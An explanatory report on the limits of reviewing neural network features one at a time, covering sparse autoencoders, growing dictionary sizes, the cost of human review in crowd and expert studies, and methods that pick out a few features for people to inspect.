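# The limits of reviewing a neural network's features one at a time

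## What a feature is and why there are so many

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A common method breaks the network's internal state into parts, gives each part a short description, and has a person check the description against evidence. This is practical for a few dozen parts, but a single language model now yields hundreds of thousands, sometimes millions, which is more than people can check by hand.

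Neurons are the most obvious parts to start from. A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains many of these small units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Text enters a language model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every neuron has an activation for every token.

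Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This makes them harder to explain than a neuron that responds only to legal text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

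The usual explanation for why there are so many features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more patterns than it has neurons by using a different but overlapping combination of neurons for each pattern. This works because most patterns are rare. Korean and Arabic text seldom occur in the same sentence, so the two can share neurons with little interference.

Superposition may well be only one cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy calculation for a network with a single on/off neuron and text in which four patterns, A to D, occur equally often and never together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network gets A right and has to guess among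 three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. So training favours the polysemantic neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways neurons can become polysemantic, such as when patterns lie at right angles to one another but don't line up with single neurons.

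A single neuron is often a poor unit to explain, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of many neurons that together track one pattern. In this report, a feature is a neuron or direction that someone treats as the unit to explain.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, called the SAE's dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial language models, and their equations are a convenient version to follow.

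Let **x** be the list of numbers that the model holds at one point in its processing of one token, and let *F* be the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in **x**, and $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU sets the activation to zero unless the weighted sum is positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild **x**:

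$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

The column $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature *i*, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is another learned offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. If only two features are active, with values 3 and 1, the reconstruction is the offset plus three times the first direction plus the second direction.

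Training adjusts all these weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over the training data:

$$\text{loss} = R + \lambda S, \qquad R = \sum_{j} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

*R* is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original numbers $x_j$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}_j$. *S* is the sparsity penalty, to which each active feature adds an amount proportional to its activation, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The factor $\ell_i$ is the length of the direction of feature *i*. Without it, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

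*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models. These SAEs replace ReLU with a function that sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Their loss penalises the number of active features, written $\|f(\mathbf{x})\|_0$, whereas the older loss penalised the sum of their activations. These changes make it easier to separate whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active. The collection also includes transcoders, which, like SAEs, use sparse features, but learn to imitate what a layer computes.

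These losses reward accurate reconstruction from few active features. They don't measure whether the features make sense to a person, so someone has to look at the features to find out.

### What a reviewer looks at

Evidence for a feature usually starts with its top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most, with the activating words highlighted. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate their features with excerpts from the 20 texts that activate each one most.

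Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one inspects only the examples that activate them most strongly. They therefore divide the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal bands and draw examples from each. They also list the tokens whose probability rises most when the feature is active, which shows the feature's effect on the output. This is a fairly independent check because the SAE in their study never had access to the model's output during training.

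One of their features, number 3450 in a dictionary of 4,096, shows how a reviewer gets from evidence to an explanation. The strong examples contain Arabic, but the feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use the same alphabet, so "text in Arabic script" fits better than "Arabic text". Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% among activations above 5 and falls to 25% among the weakest.

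The feature mostly promotes tokens that are Arabic characters or fragments from which the model assembles them. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. In a random sample, however, the feature did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature was active on those five. A careful reviewer might write, "Active on most text in Arabic script; makes further Arabic script more likely." That description is mostly right, but it doesn't explain many of the weak activations.

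Reviewing individual neurons would have missed this Arabic script feature. The neuron whose activations track it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script makes up only a small share of its examples. One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He could not form even a hypothesis about the median neuron, but he had a confident, specific explanation for the median feature sample. The gap is large, although he was a co-author and the only annotator.

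Sometimes the listed examples are too few and a reviewer has to construct new ones. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelt variable name in Python code. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme but not in English prose, suggesting that it represented typos in code. But it was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they interpreted it as representing a broad class of errors in code. Forcing the feature to a high value made the model produce an error message for code that had no bug.

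Researchers disagree about how much of a feature's activity its explanation has to cover. Templeton and colleagues call one feature "Golden Gate Bridge", and nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include references to other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name gives false security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the largest activations affect the model most, so getting those right matters more. Both points hold, so a label good enough for steering the model may be too narrow for predicting when the feature will be active.

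### How the count grew

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a single layer of 512 neurons. The one they studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues trained one with almost 34 million features.

| Source | What the dictionary describes | Number of features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bricken and colleagues | One layer of 512 neurons in a small language model | 512 to 131,072 (4,096 in the main study) |
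| Templeton and colleagues | The middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 models, SAEs at single sites | About 16,000 to 1 million |

Some features in a dictionary are dead, meaning that they never activate over a large sample of text. In the Claude study, which used a sample of 10 million tokens, about 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million to explain. The dictionary of 4,096 had 168 dead features and another 292 that were almost never active.

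The dictionaries in everyday use are smaller than the largest on record. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a system for checking explanations, put the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features and say that inspecting that many by hand is infeasible. The SAEs for Gemma, Llama and Mistral models that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) evaluates fall in the same range, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each. Google's guide to one part of the Gemma collection, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, generally recommends dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 features, although versions with a million exist.

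Those figures are for one dictionary, but a model has many places to put one. The Gemma collection covers three sites in every layer and adds a transcoder for each layer. Using the 256,000-feature version of all four would give about a million features for a single layer.

### Why larger dictionaries keep finding more

The researcher chooses *F* before training starts, so the number of features is partly a decision. There are two obstacles to finding a natural stopping point, a size at which the dictionary contains everything and any further columns stay empty.

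Feature splitting is the tendency of a larger dictionary to divide one feature into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues traced it in base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, of which one was more active on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary split into two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest.

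The loss helps to explain this. Suppose a model represents ten related patterns with nearly parallel directions. A small dictionary has room for only one column for the whole group, and its direction fits each pattern only roughly. With ten columns, training can assign one to each pattern, which improves the reconstruction. Only one feature is still active at a time, so the sparsity penalty need not rise. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would eventually reach an idealised set of features, but nobody knows how large that set is.

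The other obstacle is that language has a very long tail of rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues compared how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occur in the training data with whether each dictionary had features for them. A dictionary became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion live features. This extrapolates well beyond any dictionary they trained, and a concept without its own feature can still appear as a combination of others ("large non-capital city" plus "in New York state" picks out New York City).

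Some of the growth in the number of features is probably an artefact. Kim and colleagues describe splits with no conceptual boundary, such as two features that divide mathematical terms arbitrarily between them. Each feature looks sensible alone, so a reviewer who checks features one at a time will not notice the split. McDougall and colleagues list feature splitting as an open problem and ask whether Matryoshka SAEs help. These train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, which encourages the smaller ones to keep broad, reusable features.

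Researchers also disagree about whether the field moved on from neurons too quickly. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they sampled had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. In one layer of a Gemma model, the share of neurons with a matching feature had stopped rising by the time dictionaries reached 256,000 features, though the largest had a million. The network's design would fix the length of a catalogue of neurons, but the catalogue could still be very long, and reviewers would again have to deal with polysemantic neurons.

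Researchers have responded to the growing number of features in four ways. Some still rely on human reviewers but choose carefully which features they look at. Others have language models write the explanations and test them. Some group related features and review each group as a unit. Others give up on a complete catalogue and explain only the features that a particular question requires.

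## What it costs people to review features one at a time

Researchers complained about the labour of inspecting networks by hand well before sparse autoencoders came into use, when they had far fewer parts to inspect. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a tool for visualising image classifiers, which Liu, Shi and colleagues designed over twelve months with a team of six deep learning researchers. The team usually looked for faults by examining what the neurons had learned, layer by layer. This could be very difficult with thousands of neurons in a layer, and the team asked for an overview of clusters of neurons.

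In *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) ran into the same problem with a single layer of 500 units. Their example network reads 100 characters of a SQL database query and predicts the next character. They plotted the activations of four units over the start of one query. One unit seemed to dip at spaces, another mirrored it, and a third tended to be active inside the words "FROM" and "table". They describe these observations as guesses from a small string and say it is impractical to repeat the exercise for all units and all queries. Their test set had 1,152 queries, so inspecting every unit on every query would take 576,000 plots, or 160 hours at one second each.

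Their remedy is to write each hypothesis as a short program. To test whether any unit detects SQL keywords, for example, the user writes a function that outputs 1 on every character of a keyword and 0 elsewhere, and the computer measures how closely each unit's activations follow that output. Testing this way takes little effort, but a person still has to think of the hypothesis, and a unit that matches none of the hypotheses stays unexplained.

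### Writing, checking and judging

"Review" can mean three jobs. Writing an explanation means studying the evidence about a feature and describing what the feature responds to or causes. Checking an explanation means testing whether an existing one fits the feature's behaviour. Judging means deciding whether a person can make sense of the feature at all, which doesn't require writing an explanation.

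Obscure features take more effort to describe. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) interpreted 200 features per layer in three image models, about 6,600 in all, and refined the results through repeated cross-checking. Features in the middle layers took substantial mental effort to interpret. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, which a reviewer can easily miss while looking for an object that the pictures share.

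The more of a feature's behaviour an explanation has to predict, the more work it takes to check. Rating plausibility is relatively quick, and two researchers did this for finished interpretations of 40 features in *From Input to Output* (2026). Predicting feature activity is slower. In *C2R* (2026), each of the three annotators had to make 450 such predictions in a test of only 30 features. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking one explanation against every image in a dataset would cost about 600 US dollars with three raters.

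Judging usually takes the least work, and it is also the job for which a sample is often enough. Someone who wants to know whether a dictionary's features mostly make sense can look at a random hundred, but someone who wants a catalogue has to explain every feature.

### A crowd study of 767 units

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger image classifiers have units that are easier to understand. Their study is also the best-documented account of what human judging requires. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters (learned weights) to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They drew 84 units at random from each model, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, so that layers with many units would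 not dominate the sample.

In each trial, a participant saw two query images, one that activated the unit strongly and one from the bottom of its activation range. The query images appeared between two sets of nine reference images, one set from each end of that range. The participant had to pick the query image that belonged with the strongly activating references, but did not have to say what the unit responded to. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

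The study had two conditions. In the natural condition, the reference images came from the training set. In the synthetic condition, an optimisation procedure generated them to push the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues left the two vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because there was no generally accepted way to generate such images for them.

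Zimmermann and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each task had 40 scored trials, at least five practice trials, and five "catch" trials with fairly obvious answers to identify people who were not paying attention. The researchers wanted 30 different people to judge each unit, so 84 units required 2,520 answers, or 63 people doing 40 trials each. Each task paid $2.79, set to match $15 an hour, so it should have taken about 11 minutes.

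The wages for one unit in one condition follow directly:

$$\frac{63 \times 2.79}{84} \approx 2.09 \text{ dollars}$$

The real cost was higher because Zimmermann and colleagues paid everyone, including people whose responses failed their checks. Only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate could take part, yet only 76,000 of the 133,310 responses passed every check. Some people had missed too many catch trials, some had finished in under 135 seconds, and some had taken part more than once. The experiment cost about 12,000 dollars including the website's fees, which is 16 cents per usable answer, or about 4.70 dollars for the 30 answers on one unit.

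Even 30 answers give only a rough estimate of a single unit's score. Zimmermann and colleagues chose that number by accepting a standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit's estimate, so a unit that scored 0.8 could plausibly have a true score of 0.7 or 0.9. That is precise enough to compare the averages of whole models, which was their purpose, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether to trust one's understanding of a particular unit.

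In the natural condition, all nine models scored about 0.8, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. The more recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Neither a larger model nor a larger training set improved the scores. For every model tested with both kinds of image, synthetic images helped participants less than natural ones. A bigger network has more units to review, and this study gives no reason to expect each one to be quicker to understand.

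The scores of about 0.8 also came from the easiest version of the task, in which the query images were the most extreme in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations, keeping the reference images the same. At the 99th percentile, scores already fell steeply in the natural condition and came close to chance in the synthetic condition. The size of a unit's drop had little to do with its score on the easiest version.

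One could object that the harder version is unfair, because a unit might respond to one kind of image at the very top of its range and to another kind just below, in which case the references don't help with the query. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that activations form a single smooth peak, with no separate clump at the top. But they show this for 15 units of GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder trials, and a single peak could still contain several kinds of image. If the objection is right, reviewers are worse off, because the top-activating examples are a poor guide to the rest of the unit's behaviour. Covering all four levels of difficulty would raise the wages to about 8.40 dollars per unit.

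Zimmermann and colleagues call testing all the units unfeasible because of the cost. They estimate that GoogLeNet alone, with roughly 7,000 units, would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. A large AI company could easily afford that, so "unfeasible" applies to an academic group's budget for comparing nine models. The money would pay for a score for each unit, but no written explanations.

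### Blind ratings of dictionary features

The units in that study were single channels of a network, and features from a sparse autoencoder are usually easier to understand. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features above raw neurons in every layer, without knowing which was which. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers gave randomly chosen features an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. But even when features are easier to understand, somebody still has to look at each one.

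Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgement. In their blind comparison of features and neurons, the annotator, Adam Jermyn, formed an interpretation of each sample and rated his confidence in it (0 to 3), how well it fitted the activating tokens (0 to 5), how well it fitted the promoted tokens (0 to 3), and how specific it was (0 to 3). The researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8 out of 14. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for samples from features.

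Jermyn scored each band of activation strength separately, and the stronger bands fitted his interpretations better than the weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same pattern with images and crowd workers. Bricken and colleagues call Jermyn's method labour intensive and describe his sample, 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, as small. Their main dictionary had 3,636 features after they set aside the dead and almost-dead ones, so Jermyn would have covered less than 5% of it even if all 162 had been features.

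Later studies used more raters but hardly more features. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a new SAE design produced more interpretable features than the standard one. Raters saw features in random order without knowing which design each came from. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was interpretable. Five people rated 150 features from one language model, and seven rated 192 from another.

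The new design scored 0.13 higher than the other on a scale from 0 ("no") to 2 ("yes"), with a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 0.26 for the difference. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the new features are at least comparable, but say they can't definitively call the features better. So 342 human reviews were too few to settle the comparison, and halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many.

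In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs, giving 405 ratings but only five features per dictionary. The raters found the three designs tested similarly interpretable. Some recent samples are smaller. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four human raters looked at generated images for 100 random features. All these studies estimate how understandable features are on average, without attempting to explain a whole dictionary.

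### The bill for a whole dictionary

The table below scales two figures up to a complete dictionary. The first is the 2.09 dollars in wages that Zimmermann and colleagues paid for 30 answers about one unit. The second is an assumed five minutes for one trained reviewer to study a feature and write a sentence about it. A reviewer who looks at weak activations as well as strong ones would probably need longer. For comparison, the 30 crowd answers took a little over eight minutes of paid time.

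| Features | Crowd judging at 2.09 dollars each | Writing at five minutes each | Working time for one person (1,800 hours a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 627 dollars | 25 hours | About 3 days |
| 16,384 | 34,243 dollars | 1,365 hours | About 9 months |
| 262,144 | 547,881 dollars | 21,845 hours | About 12 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,090,000 dollars | 83,333 hours | About 46 years |

The money column gives the price of judging whether people can make sense of each feature, while the hours are the time it takes to write an explanation that nobody has checked. A laboratory that wanted both the judgement and the explanation would have to add the two together. The crowd price also comes from a task with pictures, which people can compare at a glance. Reading 18 passages of text would take longer, so reviewing a language model's features would probably cost more.

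Reviewing 300 features by hand is routine, and most of the studies above are roughly that size. Reviewing 16,384, the low end of the usual range for a dictionary, would be slow and dull but possible. The team that interpreted 6,600 image features reviewed 40% of that number. The common claim that people can't inspect a dictionary by hand is therefore too strong for the smallest ones in regular use. It is much more convincing at 262,144 features, since a dozen people would need a year to review one dictionary at one site in one layer. Reviewing the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about a million hours.

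At that size, expertise is a constraint as well as money. Crowd workers can match pictures after five practice trials, but writing a good explanation of a feature that responds to errors in code requires someone who can read code. Bricken and colleagues say that scaling the analysis would remain a fundamental barrier even if sparse autoencoders solved superposition completely.

### Errors, retraining and interactions

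Every figure in the table assumes that one review per feature is enough and that reviewers make no mistakes. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers experienced in the field agreed on whether an interpretation was plausible for 37 of 40 features, or 92.5%. (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.826.) Even with agreement this high, reviewers would disagree on about 1,200 features in a dictionary of 16,384, and finding them would mean reviewing every feature twice. Crowd workers are less reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% when workers labelled images for neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

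Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for which two of its authors inspected 30 random features per SAE, warns of two errors. A reviewer may confidently assign one meaning to a feature that has several, or dismiss an abstract feature because its pattern is hard to spot in a list of examples. A second reviewer who looks at the same examples does little to prevent either error.

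Reviewers also have to start again when researchers retrain the SAE or change the model underneath it, because a new training run produces a new dictionary and the old explanations don't automatically apply to it. Researchers retrain often. Bricken and colleagues published activating examples for the features of 90 dictionaries, all from work on very small language models. Their features for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew each had a close counterpart in a second run, with correlations of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92, so a reviewer could reuse those explanations after a quick check. But the researchers had picked out these features for detailed study, and others may have no close counterpart.

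Interactions between features may be the largest omission when people review features one at a time. A dictionary of *n* features contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the dictionary roughly quadruples the pairs. Three hundred features make 44,850 pairs, which would take one person about two years of full-time work at five minutes each. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, and one with a million features has about 500 billion. These counts are upper limits on the pairs that need review, because only a few features are active at any moment and the features in most pairs probably never affect each other in a way that matters.

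But some pairs of features do matter, even when the goal is only to explain one feature. The main base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is inactive on single digits, which a sibling feature covers, and on hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. A reviewer who looked only at the base64 feature would see gaps in its activity but couldn't explain them.

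## Keeping people as reviewers and choosing what they look at

The cost table above assumes that somebody reviews every feature in a dictionary. One response is to drop that assumption but keep people as the reviewers. An explanation is meant to help a person understand a network, so on this view human judgement is the standard it has to meet, and an automatic score is useful only as far as it agrees with people. Some of the judgements also concern what a network ought to do. For example, a classifier might recognise ducks partly by the water around them. Whether that is acceptable depends on where somebody plans to use the classifier, so no measurement of the network can settle it.

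Most questions don't require people to judge a million features, because most features have little effect on any one decision. If a few dozen features account for nearly all of a decision, a careful person can review them in an afternoon. Showing people fewer examples of each feature saves more time.

### Five features for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used this approach to look for misleading cues in image classifiers. They call a feature core for a class if it responds to part of the object, such as a bird's head, and spurious if it responds to something that tends to appear with the object, such as water. Their data came from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on deliberately altered images, which tends to make features easier to interpret. Its last layer multiplies 2,048 features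 by weights and adds them up to give each class a score. A feature can be core for one class and spurious for another, so reviewers have to judge about two million pairs of a class and a feature.

To choose among them, Singla and Feizi calculated how much each feature contributes to a class on average. The importance of feature *j* for class *i* is

$$\text{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's mean activation over the training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects the feature to the class. A feature with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class's score on average. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 classes. That gave 1,160 pairs, or 0.24% of the possible pairs for those classes.

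Five crowd workers judged each pair of a class and a feature. They looked at images the network had assigned to the class, specifically the five that activated the feature most, with the activating region highlighted. They said whether that region showed the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer decided the label. At ten cents per task, 5,800 judgements come to about 580 dollars in wages.

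The workers' answers depended on how the question was worded. In early trials, the researchers defined a spurious attribute as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then called limbs spurious for dogs, because people can recognise a dog without seeing its limbs. The final version instead asked whether the attribute was part of the object.

Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious pair. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Singla and Feizi then checked whether the labels predicted the behaviour of an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the highlighted regions. The network recognised 95.4% of drakes in the original images. Noise in the region of any spurious feature lowered that figure by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in the region of any core feature lowered it by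 at most 4.6.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the review to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 pairs spurious, spread over 357 classes. Wang and colleagues then tested 89 models on those classes. Accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower on the images where the spurious cues were weakest than on those where they were strongest. The drops tended to be largest in the same classes from model to model (the average correlation between models was 0.69). So reviewing one network's features was informative about many others, which partly answers the worry that reviewers must start again with each new network. These models had mostly trained on the same images, however, so the result may not hold for models trained on different data.

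The limit of five features per class was a budget decision and was probably too low. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, and they suggest that a thorough analysis may need to include lower-ranked features. The total of 630 is therefore best read as a minimum.

### Making a network depend on fewer features

Ranking features doesn't change the network, so the features below the cut-off still affect its output. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how much by restricting the last layer of several networks to the features with the largest weights. They also trained a sparse replacement for each last layer, in which most features have a weight of exactly zero, and restricted it in the same way.

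| Task and network | Original layer, all features | Original layer, top features only | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, top features only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 (top 10) | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on altered images (top 10) | 61.2% | 29.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, BERT language model (top 5) | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

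In the sentiment task, the original layer's top five features did little better than chance, while the remaining features still reached 91.3%. A reviewer who studied only the top five would have learned almost nothing about how the classifier works. The second row raises doubts about Singla and Feizi's approach, because they reviewed five features per class in the same kind of network. The figure doesn't apply directly to their work, since they included mean activation in their ranking and Wong and colleagues used weights alone. It does show that the top-ranked features can leave out much of what drives a decision.

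To train the sparse layers, Wong and colleagues used the elastic net, a standard statistical method that adds a penalty to the prediction error:

$$\lambda \left[ \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha \sum_j |\beta_j| \right]$$

The $\beta_j$ are the layer's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums. The sum of absolute values pushes small weights to exactly zero, so raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features in use. On ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier, compared with 2,048 in the original.

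People understood the sparse layer better than the original. Crowd workers saw five randomly chosen features that a layer used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and picked which of three images the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

The obvious weakness is that reviewers are now studying a different classifier from the one in use. Wong and colleagues did find one fault that was also in the original. They examined a detector of toxic comments whose developers had trained it not to treat words for religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the words displayed for features that counted against toxicity. This suggested that the developers had reversed the bias without removing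 it, and a test on the original supported that. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic in 62.2% of cases for the original, compared with 74.4% for the sparse version.

### Editing a classifier by hand

*Sparse Feature Circuits* applies the same strategy to SAE features in a language model. The researchers ranked features by their indirect effect, which is the change in some measure *m* of the output when they set one feature *a* to zero and let the rest of the computation proceed:

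$$\text{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

Here *x* is an input and *m* might be the log-probability of the right answer. Measuring each feature's effect on *m* directly would need a separate run per feature, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which indicate how sensitive *m* is to a small change in each feature. The features with effects above a threshold, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

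The researchers tested the method on a classifier that used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by detecting gender alone. The researchers had 18 dictionaries of 32,768 features each for the model's six layers, or about 590,000 features in total. The circuit behind the classifier's answers contained 67 of these features. For each one, they read the text that activated it most and looked at the tokens it affected most. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

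The results below come from a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match a person's gender, so the ideal is about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
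| Removed by hand, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed automatically, using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The comparison with automatic removal is the best evidence here for human review. The automatic method used balanced labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender. Without those labels, human reviewers matched its overall accuracy and did better on the worst-performing group. At five minutes per feature, their review would have taken less than six hours. The researchers abandoned a version with neurons because essentially none of the neurons were interpretable.

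This case was easy in one respect because the researchers had planted the gender bias themselves and knew what an irrelevant feature might look like. A reviewer who didn't know what was wrong with the classifier would have a harder task.

A short list can also leave out much of the behaviour. On four grammar tasks, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on average. But in a case study of one task, the researchers raised the threshold to keep the circuit small enough to annotate, and the remaining 86 nodes accounted for only 21% of the performance. These circuits also include some nodes that a reviewer can't interpret, because they are reconstruction errors, the part of the model's state that the SAE failed to capture.

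### Fewer examples for each feature

The cost of checking an explanation depends on how many examples people have to label. Many crowd studies ask only whether the explanation fits a feature's top-activating images. Besides neglecting weaker activations, this can't reveal whether other images that match the explanation fail to activate the feature, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. They use the correlation between activation and concept over a whole dataset *D*:

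$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on image *i*, and $c_i$ is 1 if the image contains the concept in the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The $\mu$ and $\sigma$ terms are means and standard deviations. A computer can calculate every $a_i$ cheaply, but people have to determine each $c_i$, so a full check costs about 600 dollars.

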